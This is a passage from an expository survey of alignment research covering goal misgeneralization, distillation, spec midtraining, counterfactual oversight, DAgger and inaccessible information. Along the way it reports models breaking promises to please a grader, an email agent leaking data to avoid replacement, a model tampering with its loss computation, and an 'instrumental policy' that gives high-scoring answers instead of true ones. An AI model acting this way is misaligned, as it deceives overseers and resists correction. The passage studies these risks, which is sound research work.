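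They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had to break an explicit promise to finish. The late snapshot broke it 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two snapshots, which suggests that the training made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

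These snapshots learned from rewards, whereas distillation trains a model to copy answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the difficulty with the CoinRun remedy applies to distillation too. Moving the coin separates two goals because the designer can still reward the right one. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding situations in which a proxy and the true objective diverge may not work against grader-following, since a model that predicts the grader correctly scores well on those too. The labels cannot separate following the grader from telling the truth when the grader is right, and training favours following the grader when it is wrong.

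### How training chooses among policies that fit

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about the choice. If h is a policy and D the training data, then:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) · P(h)

Policies that fit the data equally well have the same likelihood P(D | h), so their relative probability after training depends only on the prior P(h). In a neural network, this prior is implicit in the architecture, the training method and whatever the model learned before.

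We can sometimes infer which goal a model learned by giving it a choice that its training data left open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape.

A language model's prior can favour a surprisingly broad policy. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered a request for a bird species with a 19th-century name that nobody uses today. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century on other subjects too. For example, when asked how many states the US has, it said 38.

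A policy of using old names for birds and behaving normally otherwise would have fitted the examples just as well. Betley and colleagues suggest that this policy had a lower prior, because GPT-4.1's training data contained plenty of text by 19th-century speakers but presumably none by people who write like them only when discussing birds. They offer this explanation after the fact and say they have no general theory for predicting how a model will generalize from a narrow dataset. Training on labels from a narrow set of questions may therefore change a model's behaviour far beyond those questions.

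Conversely, training on one set of questions can ruin performance on another that needs the same skill. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained it to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, in equal measure. Both were good at multiple-choice questions, and the questions were identical except for their labels. Alice answered only those labelled "Distribution: A" and refused the others, while Bob answered only those labelled "Distribution: B".

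Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero, because it now nearly always answered as Alice. A larger version had six labels and twenty characters, and each character answered under three of the labels. Training under A, D and F raised accuracy to about 60% under those labels and reduced it to zero under B, C and E.

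They explain this by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies πᵢ with weights wᵢ that add up to one:

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x)

Let rᵢ be the average training reward of policy i, and J = Σ wᵢrᵢ the average for the whole mixture. Each weight comes from an adjustable number ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(ηᵢ). If training follows the gradient, then ηᵢ changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − J). Policies with less than the highest reward eventually lose all their weight. For two policies i and j that share the highest reward r*:

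d/dt log(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − J)

This is positive if policy i starts with more weight, so its lead grows until the mixture earns the highest reward. Training widens the gap even though the data favour neither policy, whereas under Bayes' rule two policies that fit equally well would keep their initial ratio.

In a further test, the labels were years. Each character answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 made the model answer those, and training on questions from 2026 then made it answer those too. Its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, so updating the training questions did not help with the following year's. Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their setup is artificial because they put the conditional policies into the model themselves. The experiment shows that this kind of failure is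 possible, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary model contains characters like Alice and Bob.

### Changing the prior with earlier training

If the prior decides which of the fitting goals a model learns, developers might try to set that prior before they train on the labels. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this by adding a stage between pretraining on large amounts of text and fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour the developers want. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec, a description of how it should behave and why.

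Their simplest test used preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

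Li and colleagues then ran a more serious test, in which the model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, none of which resembled this situation. The document stage and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on examples that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

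The documents' advantage shrank as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. With 80,000 examples instead of 1,250, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Fine-tuning without the documents needed about ten times as much data in that comparison, but the test became too easy to show whether the documents still helped at the largest amount of fine-tuning data.

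They also compared specs that contained only rules with specs that explained the rules too. With rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explanations of the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This result is relevant to distillation, which discards the overseer's reasoning. More policies are consistent with a bare answer than with an answer that includes its reasons, so some of the discarded reasoning might help determine which goal the model learns.

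Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, confirmed the basic effect and found that it takes little to undo it. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a fictional charter or by lowest cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about one motive or the other, then on 8,192 assignments where both motives gave the same answer. On new assignments where the motives conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

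They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%, and the profit model went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

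Misplacing the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to steer the agent towards the right goal, while here conflicting examples steered the model away from it even though they made up only 2% of the data. In both cases, a few examples that separated the goals outweighed everything that had favoured one of them in advance. An overseer who makes the same kind of mistake in one label out of fifty might also steer the model away from the right goal.

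The documents also helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. The documents raised how often GLM-4.5-Air followed these two from 19% to 53%, and how often a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a model applying them. The documents' effect also depended on the type of training. In another Gemma model, they made a difference of 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and the researchers expect that leading AI companies have better methods than the public ones they used.

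OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. Two versions of a model about the size of o4-mini were each trained on some 340 million tokens of documents, one on documents about AI systems that behaved well and the other on documents about systems that behaved badly. Both then went through reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good behaviour did best. On more realistic conversations, the two versions showed no consistent difference, and on agentic tests neither differed significantly from a model that had not been trained on the documents. This doesn't directly contradict the cheese experiment. The documents were stories about AI systems and did not explain a spec, and no fine-tuning on good behaviour followed, so there was no ambiguous training data whose interpretation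 the documents could affect.

A second OpenAI study changed the rewards instead of the prior. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about risks. Compared with a model trained with the same amount of computation, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including some for deception and for cheating on coding tests.

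In a control run that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model made no significant gains on the ten evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues checked. Rewarding beneficial traits produced significant gains on seven of them, so the improvement depended on what the grader rewarded and not only on the choice of questions. This is the most encouraging of these results for anyone who has to train on one set of questions and deploy on another. But, as Højmark and colleagues warn, a model that aims at the grader's approval may also do well on alignment evaluations, so we can't tell from good scores alone which policy the model has learned.

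### Does a question-answerer have goals?

The word "goal" may seem odd for a distilled model, which takes in a question and puts out an answer. One could argue that the model has no plans and isn't trying to bring anything about, so if it answers 4 minutes instead of 11, it has learned the wrong function, and "goal" only makes an ordinary error sound sinister. Langosco and colleagues partly support this objection. They acknowledge that goals and capabilities are hard to disentangle in supervised learning, and they chose reinforcement learning because both have formal counterparts there, in the reward function and the dynamics of the environment.

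The reply is that the definition doesn't depend on plans or desires. Shah and colleagues explicitly do not require the model to represent a goal internally, and Gopher's "What's 6?" counts as goal misgeneralization whether or not Gopher wanted to ask it. Friedl and colleagues likewise state that their results apply to systems that are not agents. The station example would work equally well with "policy" in place of "goal" throughout.

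A purely behavioural definition risks being too easy to satisfy, since any function is consistent with the goal of computing that function. Shah and colleagues guard against this by looking for a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible. The task "repeat the designer's figure" would pass this test, but a list of unrelated wrong answers wouldn't. The distinction is useful because errors that follow a policy are predictable. They all go in the same direction, and a few well-chosen examples may correct them.

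Some worries about goal misgeneralization assume more about the model. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that behaves well in training because it knows its developers would otherwise shut it down. Such a model would need to know about its own situation and care about outcomes beyond the next answer, and a wrong figure for a deep station is not evidence of either.

### Labels that the model helped to produce

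None of these experiments trained a model on an amplified overseer's answers. The labels or rewards came from existing answer keys, synthetic examples, programs or automated graders, and the model being trained never helped produce its own labels in the way amplification requires.

Amplification could reduce the problem, because some of the overseer's subquestions may happen to separate policies that the original questions did not. An overseer who asked whether smoke could reach a stairway, and got the right answer, would label the deep station 11 minutes. Training on the deep-station question with that label would rule out the policy of repeating the designer's figure, much as the misplaced coins ruled out running to the end in CoinRun. It would not separate the other three policies, because the overseer's answer, and therefore the scoring program's expected answer, would also be 11 minutes.

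It could also make the problem worse, because a helper's wrong answer can end up in the next round's labels. Suppose the model has learned to repeat designers' figures, and the overseer relies on it for the evacuation times of the stations on a new line. Repeating designers' figures was at first one of several policies that fitted the labels, and now it fits them best. If the 2% result carries over, this wouldn't have to happen often to matter.

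Researchers could test which of these effects is stronger. They would train a model on first-round labels that fit several policies, then have it serve as the overseer's helper in a second round, on questions where those policies disagree. They could then compare the second-round labels with the correct answers and count how many repeat the model's mistake.

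## Labelling a random sample of live questions

An obvious remedy for distribution shift is to label questions from deployment. Paul Christiano calls one way of doing this counterfactual oversight. The model answers every live question, then an unpredictable random draw selects a few for the overseer to label. The labels are used both to test the model and to train it.

### The procedure

Each time a question arrives:

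1. The model answers it by predicting what the overseer would say if consulted.
2. The system tosses a heavily biased coin. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests a probability of heads of, say, 0.001%.
3. On tails, nothing more happens. On heads, the overseer answers the question too, possibly long after the model's answer has gone out.
4. The developers train the model on the overseer's answer.

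The name comes from the model's task, which is to predict the result of a consultation that almost never takes place.

At Christiano's rate, a service that receives a million questions a day would need about ten labels a day, and the overseer could spend hours on each. Christiano imagines using a democracy as the overseer, although he admits this would raise practical issues. An amplified overseer is also slow and expensive, so it is well suited to labelling only a few questions.

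Let s be the probability of heads. Because s is the same for every question, the probability that a labelled question is q equals the probability that a deployment question is q:

p_label(q) = p_deploy(q) · s / Σ [p_deploy(q′) · s] = p_deploy(q)

The ratio w(q) is therefore 1 for every question. If 5% of the questions put to the legal assistant concern immigration, about 5% of its new labels will too, whether or not the designers anticipated the topic. If the sample also includes questions that the overseer asks the model as a helper, it will cover the missing subquestions too. This method can address four of the five kinds of mismatch described earlier, but not the one caused by questions the overseer can't answer.

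Careful developers already do something similar. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano notes that they keep collecting data after release and try to make it resemble the data the system will receive. Drawing the questions at random adds a formal guarantee. If the learner can't predict which questions will be labelled, it can't tell them apart from the rest, so a model that behaves well on the labelled questions must also behave well on the others. Christiano expects this to be overkill in most cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training examples. He studies it to check that at least one solution with fairly low overhead would still work for very powerful systems.

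### What the guarantee depends on

The model must not be able to predict which questions will be labelled. If developers label questions only during office hours, and each question carries a timestamp, training doesn't directly constrain the model's answers at night. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model that failed on questions whose label was missing from its training. A model trained only on office-hours labels could fail similarly at night, even if every label were correct and the model agreed with all of them.

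The overseer has to be competent. Christiano argues that if a model predicts the overseer very well, any failure comes from either a prediction error or a mistake the overseer would also have made. Sampling helps only with prediction errors. An overseer consulted once a century may also have forgotten what to do, so Christiano proposes having one person oversee thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day.

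Training has to continue, because once it stops, the sample describes only the questions people were asking before then. Even if training continues, when the immigration rules change overnight it takes on average 1/s questions about the new rules to get the first label, which is 100,000 questions at a labelling rate of 0.001%. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, warns in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a model built with current techniques might perform very badly while it is still adjusting, "possibly in a malign way". A more capable model might need fewer labels because it could draw on other evidence about the overseer. In Christiano's example, anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

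Finally, single errors have to be tolerable, because the label arrives after the answer and can only improve later ones. If an architect has already built the exits of a deep station for an evacuation time of 4 minutes, a label of 11 minutes comes too late. Developers could withhold high-stakes answers until the overseer had checked them, but that would be ordinary human approval, with its delays.

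### Why the overseer should not see the model's answer

Dai adds that the model's output must not influence the label, a condition people usually take for granted in supervised learning. The overseer may look at the question, but the model's answer should stay in a protected system until a simple program compares it with the finished label.

An answer can make itself come true. A commenter on Dai's post gives the example of a trusted prediction that a company's shares will fall by the end of the day. Everyone believes it and sells, and the shares fall. If the label is the closing price, training rewards the model for causing the fall. Something similar can happen with a question about a fixed fact. An overseer who has seen the model's answer of "4 minutes" may search less carefully for a blocked stairway, and training would then reward answers that overseers find easy to accept.

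How strictly developers must hide the answer depends on the question. Reading a prediction of a station's evacuation time doesn't change that time, so the user can have the answer immediately as long as the overseer doesn't see it. Reading a prediction of the share price does change the price, so nobody can see the prediction on the sampled occasions. Hiding it may not be enough if several organisations run such systems. The same commenter points out that unless they all use the same random draw, the other systems' predictions still move the market while one system's is hidden, and the systems may learn to manipulate through one another.

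Dai first thought that isolating the answer ruled out tampering with the training signal, but changed position after the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected. The program that computes the loss is a physical system, and a model might find a way to interfere with it. One model might aim to keep its answer close to the label, and another to make the program report a low loss. They would behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so the labels could not distinguish them. Even a model that aimed to match the label might try to do so by changing the label. *Human in counterfactual loop* similarly concedes that a system motivated to cut people out of the loop would have many opportunities, and that consulting people at random does not fundamentally change that.

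In iterated amplification, the condition can hold only partly. The overseer can avoid seeing the model's answer to the sampled question, but it still relies on copies of the model to answer the subquestions. If those copies repeat designers' figures, their mistake can still end up in the label. Developers could reduce this influence by having the overseer work out some of the sampled answers without the model's help. Each of those labels would take much more work, and the method would be limited to questions that a person can answer unaided.

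### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the overseer labels 3,000 randomly chosen answers and disagrees with none of them. If the model's true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

As a rule of thumb, if the overseer labels n answers and finds no disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is p ≈ 3/n. For 3,000 answers, the limit is about 0.1%, which would still allow about 1,000 disagreements in a million questions. To lower the limit to one in a million, the overseer would have to label about three million answers without finding a disagreement. A single disagreement among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

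The limit also applies only to the whole mix of questions. If one question in 10,000 concerns some obscure kind of trust, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none, and the model could be wrong about every question on such trusts.

Each label can be a fair test if the developers compare it with the model's answer before they train on it. But if they keep training during the sampling, the model changes. A sample with no disagreements then puts an upper bound on the average disagreement rate across the versions that gave the answers, and the latest version's rate may be different.

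The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put a harder case to Christiano in an online discussion. Suppose a model trains on N answers and then gives 10N more, all to questions from the same source, and each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic. The chance of no catastrophic answer during training is about 90%, since (1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ ≈ e^(−0.1), and the chance of at least one in the later 10N answers is about 63%, since 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63. These odds don't depend on the model predicting which answers will be labelled, so making the draw unpredictable doesn't help. Christiano agreed that the method bounds only average quality and that developers need something else for failures too rare to appear in training. One option is a generalized form of adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model fail. But he replied that without good labels for the new questions "you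 weren't even in the game", because however well the search worked, nobody could tell whether a behaviour was good or bad.

### Inputs that the model brings about

Dataset aggregation (DAgger) is the remedy mentioned earlier for situations that a model's own steps create. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and compared its error bound with that of plain imitation.

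In plain imitation, a learner trains only on situations the expert got into. Suppose it errs with probability ε per step in those situations, and a task has T steps. The chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the learner may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and may get all the remaining steps wrong, up to T of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as:

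Tε × T = T²ε

If T is 100 and ε is 0.1%, that is ten mistakes.

With DAgger, the expert demonstrates the task in the first round. In later rounds the learner acts, sometimes with the expert taking some of the steps. The expert records what it would have done in every situation that came up, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. If the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into is ε, the extra cost is at most:

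uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The full theorem adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. If u is 1, the bound in the example is 0.1 mistakes instead of ten. If one wrong step can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is no better than the other bound.

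Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space. Plain imitation did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the learner had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the expert then labelled those situations with the right action, and the learner learned to get out. The gain was small in handwriting recognition, where only the previously predicted letter carries over to the next step. DAgger got 85.5% of letters correct, against 83.6% for plain imitation.

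In iterated amplification, u depends on how well the overseer recovers from a bad subanswer. If the overseer checks σ⁸(1) by a second method, u stays small. Otherwise, a single wrong fourth power may cause errors in the powers computed from it.

More recent theory narrows the gap between the two methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. They proved that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses the same policy at every step, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than T². Without further assumptions, querying the expert during training cannot improve on this. They still expect querying to help in practice, for reasons the standard theory is too coarse to capture.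 Their main results also assume that the learner could represent the expert exactly. This is a strong assumption for a distilled model, which has to reproduce in one call what a person and several helpers worked out together.

### On-policy distillation

Since 2025, AI companies have widely used on-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger, to train smaller language models from larger ones. The smaller model, or student, writes its own answer, and the larger model, or teacher, scores every token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe the method's purpose as closing the gap between fixed demonstrations and the histories a model encounters in deployment.

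A common score is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for each token is the average over the student's own choices x of:

log π_student(x) − log π_teacher(x)

Each probability is conditional on what the student has already written. The average is zero when every possible next token has the same probability under both models, and it is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

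Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compared on-policy distillation with training on worked answers in competition mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 60% on the AIME 2024 problems after training on 400,000 worked answers from a larger model. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering some 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70%. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% with worked answers alone would have taken about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on what is counted. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning from the same starting model reached 67.6% in 17,920.

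For software agents, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, went back to something closer to the original method. Student and teacher took turns at random, with the teacher acting less often as training went on, and the teacher supplied its own action as the label at every turn. They tested two small students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues:

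| Training method | Issues solved, 4B student | Issues solved, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

They also measured how far the 4B student diverged from the teacher in situations the student's own actions had led to. With plain imitation, the reverse KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. After the low point, more demonstrations went with worse agreement in these situations, as one would expect if the demonstrations didn't cover them.

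*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested whether the teacher also does badly in the odd situations a weak student creates, by letting it take over late in a task from the points where an untrained student disagreed with it most. In every environment, the teacher did better from there than the student had. A teacher may therefore be able to act well in situations where its token-by-token scores are a poor guide. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of how such scores can mislead. A student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher penalized the phrases that led to the error but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written. An overseer who answers the question afresh, as counterfactual oversight requires, would not depend on the student's reasoning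 in this way.

In all of these experiments, the teacher was a program that could easily label every step. An amplified overseer can't do that, because each label takes a person's time.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

Random sampling spends most of its labels on questions the model would have got right, and finds mistakes only after the model has made them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks first. It keeps a set of models of the person it is imitating, all reasonably plausible given that person's past answers. For each possible answer a to a question x, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, and gives the answer itself with only that probability:

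P(a) = min π(a | x), over all models π in the plausible set

It asks the person with the probability left over:

θ = 1 − Σ P(a)

Suppose three plausible models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to the overseer calling a station "safe", and so 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to "unsafe". The imitator says "safe" with probability 0.3, says "unsafe" with probability 0.1, and asks the overseer with probability 0.6. If the true model of the overseer is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to give an answer itself than the overseer is to give that answer.

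A number α controls how many models count as plausible, and a smaller α admits more of them. The true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks the person less and less often, and that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The second result addresses the harm from single errors more directly than a bound on average loss does. They point out that people keep devastating events very improbable, so a guarantee that assumes a fixed maximum harm per mistake can miss what matters most.

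In their toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the agent an average of about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client quit.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than that result. The theorem on asking limits the sum of θ³ over all time to |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. With the example's 17 actions, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights for all the models, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. Cohen and colleagues say the two main weaknesses are that the true model has to be among those considered, which is often unrealistic, and that someone has to choose α without knowing w. A neural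 network trained in the usual way also has no explicit list of weighted models.

The idea is still attractive for goal misgeneralization. If the plausible set contained all four policies that fitted every label for shallow stations, the imitator would answer by itself on shallow stations, where the policies agree. On the deep station they give 4, 5, 6 and 11 minutes, so the lowest probability they assign to each answer is zero and the imitator would be certain to ask. Unlike the remedy in CoinRun, this doesn't require anyone to know in advance which policies to separate, but the learning method would have to keep all four as candidates instead of settling on one.

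### When the overseer's own answer is wrong

When the imitator asks about the deep station, the overseer misses the smoke and answers 6 minutes. A random draw that selected this question would produce the same label, and so would DAgger. All three methods change which inputs are labelled, but the same overseer provides the labels. Here the label is wrong, so it counts against the one policy that gives the right answer.

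Models pick up their teachers' mistakes, though how quickly depends on the training method. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end an eight-item list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. The students almost never made this error beforehand. Fine-tuning them on the teachers' outputs raised their error rate by 19 to 23 percentage points. On-policy distillation that trained students towards the teacher's choices raised it by 13 to 23 points within 42 steps. The reverse-KL version raised it by less than 0.05 points in that time, because it gives little weight to tokens the student rarely produces. But some students acquired the error with longer training, and a Qwen3 student that already made it in as few as 0.11% of its outputs picked it up within the 42 steps. Distillation in iterated amplification copies the overseer's answers, so it resembles the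 methods that passed the error on quickly.

Counterfactual oversight needs so few labels that the overseer could spend more time on each station and consult more helpers, one of whom might think of the smoke. An overseer that remained unsure could decline to answer, but the question would then drop out of training, and deep stations would again be more common in deployment than among the labels. If the overseer would miss the smoke however long it looked, 3,000 sampled questions about such stations would all get wrong labels, and a model that could work out the right figures would score worse for giving them.

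## Questions the overseer cannot answer

Developers could avoid wrong labels by training only on questions that the overseer reliably gets right. The training set would then exclude deep stations, and the developers would have to hope that a model trained to give true answers about shallow stations also gives them about deep ones. Christiano argued in 2020 that this generalization may fail even if every label is correct and the model represents the answer internally.

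### Accessible and inaccessible information

Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Its developers can check the prediction by waiting for her to speak. The model may represent her thoughts in detail to predict her words well, but nobody can check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way. Christiano calls what Alice will say accessible information and what she is thinking inaccessible information.

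Under Christiano's definition, information can be accessible in two ways:

- Direct checking: the developers can verify it themselves, possibly using other accessible information. Being able to do so once during training is enough.
- Transfer: the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides this information. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next year.

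Developers can use the information they gain by transfer to check further claims, and training on those claims may transfer to still others. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under both steps, and everything else is inaccessible. For example, the contents of a bank statement are accessible, but how much money the customer really has may not be.

The set of questions an overseer can answer can change. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers could only infer its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846.

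Transfer gives developers less assurance than checking does. One commenter pointed out that the simplest model might give a false answer to a question nobody can check. Christiano replied that this would not count as transfer, so a model that put Neptune's weight at 100 kg would not make the weight accessible. The commenter responded that developers who can't tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer gain little from this distinction. A fact may therefore be accessible in Christiano's sense even though nobody has good reason to trust the model's answer.

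### Three models and one training objective

Suppose the developers also want to ask about Alice's feelings. They reward correct answers to questions they can check, and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. Christiano compares three models. In the table, Alice is secretly miserable, but the person asking would readily believe she is happy.

| Model | "What will Alice say if I ask how she is?" | "Is Alice happy?" | What the model needs |
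|---|---|---|---|
| M, which reports only accessible facts | "Fine, thanks" | No usable answer | A representation of Alice |
| M*, which also reports the rest truthfully | "Fine, thanks" | "No" | M, plus a way to put Alice's thoughts into words |
| The instrumental policy | "Fine, thanks" | "Yes" | M, plus a rule for picking the answer that would score best |

Training can easily rule out M, which has nothing credible to offer about Alice's feelings. It is much harder to separate M* from the instrumental policy. Let L(x, y) be the loss that training would assign to answer y on question x. The instrumental policy gives the answer

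y = argmin E_M[L(x, y′)], over all possible answers y′

where E_M is the average according to M's own predictions. The developers compute the loss during training, so the loss is accessible and M can predict it. The policy only has to replace "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer to that question would score best?"

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A model that predicts checkable facts well holds further knowledge that it doesn't report.
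2. Reporting this knowledge takes extra machinery, which puts it into terms people understand.
3. Giving the answer that would score best takes only the substitution of one question for another.
4. Both policies fit the labels equally well.
5. Training may therefore select the instrumental policy.

### Objections to the argument

Alex Flint, in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), illustrates hidden knowledge with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. A network trained on a few hundred days of planetary positions accurately predicts their positions far ahead, so it has presumably discovered the laws of gravity in some form, but nobody can read them off its weights. A commenter objected that ancient astronomers predicted the positions of stars without those laws. The objection is fair, because accurate forecasts alone don't show which facts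 a model has represented.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) provides more direct evidence that language models can know more than they report. It adapts a forensic test that looks for a stronger response to the true detail of a crime than to plausible decoys. A model is given a question with several candidate answers, and its internal states are used to identify which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method identified the correct answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 when the models knew it and 0.28 to 0.40 when they didn't, where chance was 0.25. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and fell to the level of an unknown question after researchers removed the knowledge. The evidence covers only facts that the researchers could check.

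The claim about extra machinery is true by definition for inaccessible information. If the simplest model of Alice's speech already described her thoughts correctly, her thoughts would be accessible by transfer. The disagreement is over how much important information is inaccessible. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect capable models to generalize to report their beliefs honestly. There may be a simple way to translate a model's picture of the world into language, and the model may learn it from training on questions that people can answer.

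Christiano replies that "predict how a person would answer" is also natural to learn, particularly for a system whose main task already involves predicting people. Such a system can reuse its existing machinery, but it might have to build the translation from scratch. Researchers can measure how well honesty transfers to harder questions only where somebody knows the answers.

Truthful reporting might also take less computation, because the instrumental policy apparently has to work out what is true and then decide what to say, while an honest model can stop after the first step. Christiano accepts that this could help if honest answers earn the best score. But the preference for simple functions is part of what makes learning work, and developers who replaced it with a preference for fast ones might get a less capable model.

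Whether the two policies fit equally well depends on the graders. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. Its true reason is that Bob refuses every third day, but "Bob refuses on cold days, and today is cold" sounds more convincing. If the graders prefer the convincing explanation, the honest policy scores worse. Christiano suggests penalizing an answer only when the graders are confident that another is better. He thinks this still has many problems, and even if it worked, it would only make the two policies fit equally well again.

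For a weak model, the difference may favour honesty. A model that understands little about its training will be bad at predicting which answer scores best, so it may start out straightforward. Developers could then try to preserve this by using each version of the model to check the next. Christiano is more hopeful about such checks on behaviour than about relying on small changes to the model to keep it honest, which seems brittle to him. He would also rather not depend on a capable model not understanding its own situation.

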